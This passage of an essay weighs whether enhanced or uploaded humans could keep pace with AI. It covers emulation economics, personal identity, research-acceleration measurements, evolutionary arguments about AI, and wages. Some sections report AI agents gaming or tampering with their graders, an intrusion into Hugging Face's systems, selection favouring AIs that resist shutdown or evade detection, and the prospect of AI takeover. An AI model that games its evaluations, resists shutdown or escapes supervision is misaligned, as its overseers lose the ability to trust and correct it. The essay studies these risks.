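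Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked which emulations would do best in such a market. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could therefore save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best performer.

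Most people would object to being deleted. Emulations that accepted it would be cheaper to employ, and where wages barely cover the hardware, even a small advantage could let them outcompete all the others. Shulman called a group of such emulations a superorganism, because its members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims as cells do for a body. Some people might accept deletion because they regard a copy made the night before as themselves, so they would see it as losing only the memories formed since then. Others might accept it as soldiers accept death, for a cause that other copies will continue.

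Superorganisms could also be formidable opponents. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its rival but would lose 90 per cent of its own population when the rival struck back. Self-interested citizens would refuse to take that risk, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. It could also staff a police force with identical officers and reset them before their loyalties changed. These officers could enforce a democratic constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, or keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

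Hanson and Shulman both describe futures in which emulated minds have a huge advantage over biological people, but neither shows that emulations could compete with machines designed from scratch. Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive before human-level AI looks much weaker than it did in 2016, because AI systems already write code and prove theorems without simulating any neurons.

### Emulations against designed machines

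An emulation has to use computing power to imitate brain tissue. After allowing for various savings, the forum memo estimates that a fairly realistic emulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second to run at human speed. Carlsmith's middle estimate for doing the brain's tasks by any method was 10¹⁵. If both estimates are about right, a well-designed system could do the same work with between a 300th and a 1,000th of the computing power. Better hardware wouldn't change this ratio, because the designed system would benefit from it too.

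The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly because the model needs so much memory. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, or nearly $14,000 an hour over five years. Electricity would add about $1,400 an hour. The total would have to fall a thousandfold before an emulation could compete for a job that pays $15 an hour. Early emulations would therefore be scientific instruments or luxuries, and Hanson's crowded labour market could develop only after a very large improvement in hardware or software.

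Speed would be similarly expensive. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a person would solve the problem of the slow human supervisor, because it could supply five hours of human judgement in 18 seconds. At the memo's rates, this would take between 4 million and 15 million H100 chips, assuming they could exchange signals quickly enough. Someone might still pay for it if they trusted a human mind more than a designed one, but on cost alone they would choose the designed one as soon as its judgement was good enough.

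An uploaded person need not stay as evolution made them. Sandberg thought that beings made of software could redesign themselves much more easily than biological ones. Simulated nerve fibres take up no room, so wiring would no longer limit the size of a brain, and an engineer could add neurons without enlarging a skull or slowing the signals. With enough experiments, someone might also find a way to give an emulation several trains of thought.

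Emulation is attractive partly because nobody needs to understand the brain to do it, but an engineer who doesn't know why a mind works would find it difficult to improve. Shulman expected most experimental changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill and a few to make them more productive. Finding those few might take thousands of trials on copies of a person, and each copy could suffer as much as the original would. Designers of artificial networks also rely on trial and error, but they can change the whole architecture and don't have to preserve a personality.

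The improvements may also remove the reasons for starting with a person. The easiest way to speed up an emulation is to replace simulated neurons with a simpler program that does the same job. Someone might begin with the parts that handle balance or digestion, which few people would miss, and go on to vision, arithmetic and planning. Moravec imagined uploads replacing parts of themselves in this way until they were no longer human.

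Bostrom developed this worry in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one of his scenarios, uploads hire specialised programs to do some of their thinking more cheaply. Those who hand over more of it do better, until the economy is full of complex activity that nobody experiences. In another, the minds remain conscious but lose humour, play, love and art, because time spent on these things brings no economic return. He pointed out that such activities may have survived in humans partly because they display intelligence and health. Software minds might be able to prove their abilities more efficiently, for example by letting others inspect them.

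Bostrom presented these outcomes as possibilities, and they depend on the strong assumptions that competition is intense and that the traits people value cost more than they earn. Some of those traits may be useful. Curiosity helps scientists, and workers who like each other often cooperate better. People today also spend a great deal on things that don't make them more productive, which they can do because their incomes are well above subsistence. An uploaded person who owned a data centre could likewise afford to keep unproductive traits, such as a sense of humour that earned nothing, but emulations in Hanson's labour market could not, because their wages would be close to the cost of their hardware.

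Bostrom concluded that only a coordinated policy, enforced everywhere, could reliably prevent this kind of evolution. Shulman's superorganisms might make such a policy easier to enforce, because they could supply inspectors whose values never change. But competition might alter the superorganisms before they agreed on anything, so Shulman recommended taking great care in choosing the first people to upload.

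### Would the uploaded person still be the same person?

All the scanning methods that might work on a whole human brain destroy it. If an emulation then wakes up with the person's memories, it isn't obvious whether the person survived or died and left a very good copy.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument for each answer in *The Singularity* (2010). For the pessimistic answer, he imagined a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed. The original person goes home from the clinic while the emulation starts up on a computer. They now lead separate lives, and the original would be unlikely to accept death just because the emulation exists. So the emulation seems to be someone else. A scanner that destroys the brain makes the emulation in the same way, which suggests that this emulation is someone else too.

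To argue that a person could survive uploading, Chalmers imagined surgeons who replace 1 per cent of a patient's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. The patient would presumably survive the first month, and no later month seems different. After 100 months the brain is entirely electronic, and if the patient survived every step, they survived the whole process. Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safest kind, especially if the patient stayed conscious throughout.

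However, small steps can add up to a large change. Removing sand one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though no single removal seems to destroy it. The argument also assumes that electronic parts can support consciousness. Chalmers defended this assumption by arguing that, if they couldn't, the patient's experience would have to fade or vanish while they went on describing vivid colours and pains exactly as before. He found it hard to believe that a person thinking normally could be so wrong about their own experience.

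Susan Schneider, another philosopher, is more sceptical in *Artificial You* (2019). Many supporters of uploading believe that a person is a pattern of information that can move from a brain to a computer. Schneider objects that a computer could run two copies of the pattern, and two beings can't both be the original person. She thinks survival probably also requires a continuous path through space and time, which a file sent to a computer doesn't have. She adds that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind is a concrete thing that has experiences.

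A supporter could answer the last point that a running program is a physical process, as a brain's activity is. The problem of two copies is harder to answer. Schneider also warns that people who replace their brains gradually might lose consciousness if chips can't support it. She proposes testing this by temporarily replacing a small part of a patient's brain with a chip and asking whether anything is missing from their experience. A patient whose chip also controlled their speech might report that all was well even if something were missing, so the test would work best on parts of the brain that don't produce the report.

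The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way around the dispute by arguing that people should care whether someone in the future will have their memories, intentions and character, not whether that someone is strictly the same person. By that standard, two good copies are at least as good as ordinary survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about uploading in a 2020 survey, more than half said it was death and only about a quarter said it was survival.

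Gradual replacement would reassure more people, but no known device can take over the work of 1 per cent of a living brain's neurons. The methods laboratories are developing lead to destructive scanning, the version that Chalmers's pessimistic argument and Schneider's objections most directly challenge.

Employers could use emulations without settling whether an emulation continues the original person's life. Sandberg and Bostrom listed an emulation that does so separately from one that can do the person's job, and a law firm that wants more of its best lawyer's work needs only an emulation that can do the job. Emulations could therefore spread through an economy while the originals' families still disagreed about whether the person had survived.

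### When keeping pace counts as replacement

Being the same person is also different from being human. Suppose a woman called Anna survives a gradual upload and then lets engineers change 1 per cent of her mind every month. Chalmers's argument would suggest that she is still Anna after 100 months. By then she might run 50 copies of herself, never feel bored and have senses that no human has. She could still be Anna but no longer be recognisably human, just as an adult is the same person they were as a baby but is no longer recognisably a baby.

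Without such changes, Anna would have closed much of the gap between brains and computers in speed and copying, but she probably still couldn't compete on cost with machines designed for the job. They would do more with the same hardware because she has to simulate all her neurons. With enough changes, she might match them. Whether humans can catch up then depends on whether the edited Anna counts as human.

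People who define human beings by their history, and who think Anna's continues unbroken, can say that some humans have kept pace. Others, who think being human requires a human body or human feelings and limitations, would say that machines have replaced her and that one of them has her memories.

Whether an emulation is the same person as the original matters to anyone who hopes to benefit from being scanned. If destructive scanning kills them, they gain from their copy's success only as parents gain from a child's. Even if scanning and later editing preserve the person, only people whose minds are scanned and kept running would keep pace. If Hanson is right that employers would mostly copy fewer than a thousand of them, billions of emulations could include almost nobody now alive.

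## Could enhancement arrive in time, or catch up later?

Every method of enhancement takes years to show results, while AI companies replace their models within months. If a couple selects an embryo in 2027, their child will reach adulthood in about 2045 and, if she becomes a scientist, will probably finish her training in the 2050s. Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company that replaced its best model only twice a year would replace it 36 times before the child turned 18.

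That child would probably gain only a few IQ points, because the stronger genetic methods don't yet work in people. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) estimates these methods are 15 to 30 years from wide use. Researchers still struggle to make several edits at once reliably, biological experiments are slow, and clinics face much tighter regulation than AI companies. Children born at the end of that wait would turn 18 between about 2058 and 2073.

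Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but developing a method could take just as long. A 2026 *FAQ* on whether advanced AI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help gives several reasons. Geneticists can study people who are already alive, but no similar data exist for implants or brain drugs, so researchers would have to test each idea on volunteers and might wait a year for one result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and each tenfold increase in an implant's electrodes may take several years of research. The FAQ predicts that all this will take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It favours genetic methods and acknowledges that it collects arguments for one side, but the slow pace of implant trials, which still aim to restore lost abilities, supports this part of its case.

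### AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines depended on machines helping to design their successors. AI companies have begun to measure how much AI contributes to this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index runs from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none had reached level 5.

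The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to measure speed more directly. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scores on an index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI.

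This estimate warrants caution because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because making each employee 12 times as productive doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

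The METR report changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dated predictions about AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a superhuman AI researcher by a choice that a company would make. If it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI, it has reached the milestone. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the first date by several methods:

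| What the method uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| A full model of AI progress, adjusted to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Growth in AI's research judgement at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up from each extra point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs | late 2027 |
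| Growth in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than the table suggests, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or other figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their group's dates have moved a good deal within a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described a December 2025 update that put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one forecaster's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These swings matter to anyone planning a research budget, but much less to the parents of an embryo selected in 2027, because even the 2034 date comes 11 years before their child grows up.

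The FAQ argues that such dates are too confident. It says AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating human work, and that faster coding does little for the research that matters most because coding never limited that research. Both points have weakened. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of judgement at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP were new, so AI could not have copied them.

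### Doubling every year against doubling every generation

A simple model shows how much the length of the cycle matters. Suppose machines and humans start with the same capacity, machine capacity doubles every year, and human capacity doubles every 25 years, or roughly once a generation. After 25 years:

machines: 2²⁵ = about 34 million times the starting capacity

humans: 2¹ = 2 times the starting capacity

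ratio: 2²⁵ ÷ 2 = about 17 million

Both rates are assumptions. The human rate is generous, since no known enhancement would double what a healthy person can do. The machine rate lies between two published trends. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web, while the energy efficiency of chips doubles about every 2.7 years. If machine capacity grew only as fast as chip efficiency, the ratio of machine to human capacity would still grow about 300-fold in 25 years.

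Growth at a constant rate can't continue forever, because physics limits what any machine can do. Once machines reach a ceiling, humans who are still improving start to catch up. If the ceiling is C times the starting capacity, humans reach it after 25 × log₂ C years. The table also shows what would happen if human capacity doubled every five years.

| Ceiling on machines (multiple of starting capacity) | Machines reach it in year | Humans reach it, doubling every 25 years | Humans reach it, doubling every 5 years |
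|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| 1 million | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| 10²⁵ | 83 | 2,100 | 415 |

The last row uses the approximate gap between today's chips and Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Humans would catch up within a lifetime or two if the ceiling is low, but would stay behind for many centuries if it is near the limits of physics.

To catch up, humans also need a ceiling at least as high as the machines'. In Hofman's model, a living brain could improve by a factor of only about 1.5, which is too little for any row of the table. Only uploads, or people who did most of their thinking on added hardware, could keep doubling for long enough. Slow but steady improvement would therefore let humans catch up only if machines stopped improving, humans continued, and those humans were willing to do most or all of their thinking on non-biological hardware.

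### Cyborg horses

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of enhancing humans to keep pace with AI. The article is on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they warn that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse that could keep up with a racing car may well be possible, but engineers would learn to build fast cars long before they learned to build such a horse, even if they started on the horse 20 years earlier.

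The comparison is persuasive as an argument about the order in which technologies arrive. A car designer can choose any engine and wheels, while someone improving a horse has to work around a living animal that nobody designed. AI developers and neuroscientists differ in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to implants, which they doubt for much the same reasons as Bostrom does. Even if an implant worked, an AI could do whatever the implant's user did, perhaps ten thousand times faster. They add that even partial success might backfire, because AI researchers could use an incomplete account of how brains represent knowledge before biologists had finished working it out.

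Unlike horses, which had no say in whether anyone built cars, people have a say about AI, and this is why Yudkowsky and Soares still favour enhancement. They want governments to halt the development of more advanced AI so that smarter people have time to solve the alignment problem of making an AI's aims reliably good for humans. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they were close to making gold. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own errors reliably enough to succeed.

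This plan requires much less enhancement than keeping pace does. The difficulty of the alignment problem doesn't double every year, so researchers who improve slowly can still reach the level it requires. In the doubling model, if the problem requires twice the present human capacity, humans reach that level in 25 years, provided that nobody builds a dangerous machine first. Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers would then need years or decades to do the work, and they say the plan can't run alongside an AI race. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another of the If Anyone Builds It pages, suggests that smarter people might also design better treaties, or speed up medicine and science enough to weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

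*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) discusses the worry that brilliant people would work on dangerous AI and bring it sooner. Without a halt to AI development, some of them surely would, since AI companies pay very well for mathematical talent. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a small group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They think slow enhancement, well-designed institutions and careful selection of visibly altruistic people would make this risk manageable. That is plausible for a small research team but much harder to arrange for a whole generation of children, whose characters nobody can assess in advance.

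### Can biology speed up, or AI slow down?

AI may speed up work on enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI systems built for biotechnology could help. Such systems could presumably design gene-editing tools, decode brain signals or trace neurons in brain scans. The time saved depends on which step is slow. Suppose a genetic method needs ten years of laboratory work and the children then need 18 years to grow up. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from 28 years to 19, and faster laboratory work could never bring it below 18.

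Uploading has the most to gain from better AI, because computers might eventually do most of the work alone and no one has to wait for children to grow up. But an AI that can work out how human brains function is already a formidable competitor, and its successor may arrive before the first upload.

Enhanced people might also develop the next generation of enhancement methods, a possibility the FAQ lists. Suppose each doubling of human capacity takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 25 years. Humans would then reach a ceiling of one million times their starting capacity in about 220 years, instead of 500 at a constant pace. The last two doublings would take less than four years each, so they could not depend on raising children.

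Iterated embryo selection, the method described on the EA Forum, would increase the gain from each human generation without shortening the wait between generations. If it made each generation eight times as capable as the last, which is wildly optimistic, machines would still pull ahead by a factor of about four million in the first 25 years. AI development also benefits from feedback, and its cycles are shorter. If machine capability doubled every six months instead of every year, the machines' lead after 25 years would be 34 million times larger than in the original model.

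Slowing AI would do more for the ratio than any of these improvements. A ten-year halt at the start of the model would cut the machines' lead in year 25 from a factor of 17 million to about 16,000. The extra ten years would be very valuable for safety research, but enhanced humans still would not keep pace. To hold the ratio steady, machine progress would have to slow 25-fold and stay slow. A permanent agreed limit on AI capability would act like the ceilings in the table, and a low enough limit could make catching up realistic.

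In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Several rival companies supported him, but President Trump dismissed the fears behind the call as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR, which was studying Anthropic at the time, found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So far the calls have had little visible effect on the pace of AI development.

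The FAQ argues that uncertainty about dates is a reason to start on enhancement now. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds an AI capable of taking over the world, the chance that nobody has done so by the time a child selected in 2027 turns 18 is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent. With a 10 per cent annual chance, it is 15 per cent. On the same assumptions, if enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by about 5 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second. The argument works if the annual risk stays moderate for decades. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, most of the risk comes long before any enhanced child can help, and such a child could help only if AI development were halted.

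### What would be left for a late arrival?

The table of catch-up times assumes that humans remain free to improve themselves for as long as they need. The FAQ's author expects that a sufficiently general AI would probably take over the world shortly after its creation. In that case, even if machine capacity reached its ceiling in year 20, humans who needed until year 500 to catch up could keep improving themselves only if whoever controlled the world allowed it.

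Suppose instead that machines stay peaceful and respect property. Whether people enhanced later could catch up then depends on why the machines stopped growing. If the machines' designs had reached the limits of physics, an uploaded person could run on the same hardware and match them kilogram for kilogram. If the machines had stopped because they were already using all the available energy, an uploaded person could expand only by getting energy from an existing owner. A swarm of machines around the Sun, such as Sandberg's Uranos, would leave very little sunlight for anyone else.

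People could protect themselves by owning part of the machine capacity from the start. If humans held a tenth of it and reinvested as fast as everyone else, they would still hold a tenth when growth reached its ceiling. But small differences in growth would ruin this plan. Suppose human-owned and machine-run businesses start out equal in size, but the machine-run ones double every year and the human-owned ones every two years, because their owners spend part of the income on living. After 20 years, humans would own about 0.1 per cent of the total. They might be far richer than anyone today and still be unable to buy much influence.

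Late arrivals have a large advantage because they can copy. Japan began to industrialise about a century after Britain and eventually reached a similar standard of living, partly by adopting machines and methods that others had already invented. Its government could choose to do this because Japan had kept its independence, whereas colonised countries had much less freedom to follow. The table's estimate of 500 years is based on humans discovering every improvement for themselves, but machines at their ceiling would probably know how to upload and improve a human mind, and could perhaps do it in months. The person would still need hardware and energy, and permission from whoever controlled them.

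## Would greater capacity lead machines to displace humans?

Falling behind machines would matter much less if people could still live well beside them. Those who argue that machines would displace humans doubt that people could. Some expect natural selection to favour machines over humans, others expect machines to push wages below what people can live on, and others fear that governments and companies will stop serving people they no longer need. All of these arguments depend on assumptions well beyond a difference in capacity.

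### Natural selection among machines

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI. Companies and armies will adapt AI agents to different jobs, so the agents will vary. Developers build new agents by modifying or imitating old ones, so traits carry over. Customers adopt some agents much more widely than others.

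Even a small advantage in copying compounds over generations. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have a trait that gets them copied 10 per cent more often in each generation. After 100 generations, more than 99 per cent will have it. That would take 2,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but only 50 years with two generations of models a year.

Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread in this way. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends harm. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will probably earn more and attract imitators. An agent built tightly into a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive.

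This is a good argument that selfish AI could arise without anybody designing it, but it mostly concerns competition among AI systems. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, have competed fiercely for decades without reducing the number of people. He separately compares AIs with humans on speed, learning and copying, and treats automation as a sign that selection already favours AIs. But someone who loses a job to a machine can still have children. More machines lead to fewer people only if the machines take something people need to live or raise families.

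### Copies of information

In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman (2024) treats evolution as a struggle among units of information, including genes, ideas and software, to avoid extinction. He counts the physical objects that store each unit and calls it extinct when none remain. Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" survives in books, computers and brains. The smallpox genome, about 185,000 letters long, has been stored on computers since the early 1990s. Adleman argues that the virus now has a second host, because a laboratory could use the file to make it again.

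From this point of view, brains are just one place to store information, and computers copy it faster and more exactly, so human bodies could look like a temporary stage in evolution. But storing Hamlet's speech on a computer doesn't remove it from anyone's memory. The amount of information in computers could grow a millionfold while people kept all of theirs. That growth wouldn't show that machines will replace people unless storing the extra information left too little land or energy for human life.

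### Bacteria and large mammals

Information capacity is also a poor guide to which living things survive. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has no brain, and its genome holds about a megabyte of information, less than a five-hundredth as much as the human genome. Bacteria still thrive alongside people because they reproduce quickly and live largely on things people don't need.

Wild mammals have done much worse than bacteria, although they are far more intelligent. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. People wanted the land many wild mammals lived on, and human intelligence helped them take it. So it matters a great deal whether machines will need the same things as people.

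In ecologists' standard model of competition, two species can coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Machines would meet this condition if they ran short of something only they need, such as chips, before they used up much farmland. For example, a data centre in a desert with its own solar panels uses very little that anyone else needs.

The separation might not last, because machines can use almost any land that gets sunlight. Suppose 2,000 square metres of cropland feeds one person and a solar farm yields an average of 10 watts per square metre. The same plot could then supply 20 kilowatts, enough for 28 H100 chips. If each chip could match one person's mental work, the landowner could use the plot to feed one worker or to power chips that do the mental work of 28. Machines could also expand into space, where they would not interfere with people until they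 began to block Earth's sunlight.

### Domestic or feral?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose traits such as docility. Wild animals vary through random mutation and inherit mainly from their parents, whereas engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals. Fierce competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products either, since airlines compete hard but few would buy a plane with a reputation for crashing.

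Governments also help select AI models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists regulators, developers and consumers among those whose choices affect which models people use, ban or copy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI will be submissive because people select it for satisfying its users.

These replies hold only to the extent that people can see what they are selecting. Hendrycks points out that an AI that merely appears useful will also spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation that involved about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents like these, but a developer who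 selects by score may end up with agents that are good at getting high scores by any means.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if highly capable AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection would probably favour those that resist being switched off. In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people neglect this possibility, because natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish, aggressive creatures and works just as well in computers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who will control the copying.

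### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of when selection would favour AI that benefits humans. Helping people takes resources that an AI could use to copy itself. If every family of AIs shares equally in the benefits, such as a richer society, those that don't help will spread faster. Selection favours helping only when people reward the helpers in particular. One possible reward is repair. Copies of a model share weights and data centres, so a single failure can stop them all, and people can choose which AIs to restart.

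A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose every copy in a family has the same probability f of helping people. In a normal year, copies that help double in number and copies that don't help triple, so the family as a whole multiplies by 3 − f. Every tenth year a failure stops all the copies, and people restart only those that helped. Over ten years the family multiplies by:

(3 − f)⁹ × f

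A family of copies dies out at the first failure if the copies never help, and grows 512-fold if they always help. It grows most, about 2,300-fold, when they help 30 per cent of the time. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, even though helping slows growth in most years. But if a quarter of the unhelpful copies could restart without people, the families that never helped would grow fastest.

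The full model suggests other ways for the advantage to disappear. A growing number of AIs may spread limited human help too thinly. Checking which AIs deserve help also takes time and money, while everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may not be enough for humans to survive. This last result assumes that unhelpful AI harms the human population, and harms it more as AIs become more numerous relative to people, so the model can't show whether machines would harm people in the first place. The model is more useful for studying AIs' dependence on people. When the AIs can't restart themselves, they never drive the human population to zero, because a decline in human help makes the AIs decline too.

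### A wage of one cent

Machines don't have to be selfish to take people's jobs. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $1 and does work that would take a person 100 hours. An employer who can buy the machine's time won't pay a person more than:

$1 ÷ 100 hours = 1 cent per hour

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for tasks whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of computing in this way. Wages for other work could rise as the economy grows, but only until somebody finds a way to measure that work. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the one-cent wage would fall below a tenth of a cent after a year.

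People could switch to other work, and there might be some for them even if machines were better at everything. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, who does a task depends on how good each candidate is at it relative to the other things they could do. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

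Smith argues that AI has a similar constraint because the supply of computing power is limited. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the computing power the AI uses could produce $2,000 if it were used for electrical engineering instead. If the AI sees the patient, society loses that $2,000. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. The human therefore keeps the job, even though the AI is five times better at it.

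The one-cent wage depends on the $1 price of machine time. If engineering firms bid that price up to $5,000 an hour, the person who takes 100 hours to do the same work could earn up to $50 an hour. Smith argues that cheaper chips won't bring this wage back down, because a richer society will want more of whatever AI does best, which keeps its time valuable. This is the weakest part of his argument, because if chip makers can keep adding chips, competition will push the price of machine time towards the cost of producing it. Buyers will use the new chips first for engineering, then medicine, then less valuable jobs. Computing stays expensive only if something prevents companies from making much more of it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, similarly objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break.

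Computing power does seem scarce for now. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. An agent running nonstop works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents would match the hours of roughly 140 million to 720 million workers, in a world with more than three billion. The scarcity Smith describes could therefore protect many jobs from the best models for a few years. It would protect them less from cheaper models, since the same memory could run billions of copies of efficient open models.

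### How low could wages go?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing grows without limit. In his model, wages settle at or below this ceiling:

wage ≤ price of computing × amount of computing needed to do the work

The ceiling could be very low or quite comfortable, depending on how many chips it takes to do a person's work. An H100 chip and its electricity cost about $33,000 over five years, or 75 cents an hour, by Ho and colleagues' figures. If one chip is enough, which would fit Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, the ceiling is 75 cents an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Matching that would take 10 to 1,000 chips, so the ceiling would be $7.50 to $750 an hour. It would fall as chips became cheaper or software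 needed less computing.

Restrepo also explains why people and machines wouldn't divide the work forever. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Suppose people ran all the farms and machines did everything else. Everything except food would become more plentiful, so it would soon make sense to use machines on farms too. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as live entertainment, but the cost of replacing them with machines would still cap their pay.

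Wages could become a negligible share of income in this economy without workers becoming poorer. If replacing the entire workforce would take one unit of computing and the machines already supply 99, wages can make up at most 1 per cent of income. If the machines' computing doubles, the maximum falls to about half a per cent, even if nobody's pay changes. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy.

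Some economists expect work to keep more of its value. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with physical tasks that require so much computing that people keep doing them for a long time, which keeps labour's share of income above zero. Language models struggle to control humanoid robots, which gives this some support but shows only that the work is hard for today's machines.

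*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, in the nearer future, further automation would reduce labour's share of American income but raise average wages, because each worker would have more machinery to work with. Labour's share had already fallen from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Pay could still collapse in particular trades even if the average rose.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it guarantees a living. People gain from trading with machines compared with not trading, but the gain could be a penny a day. His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

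output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

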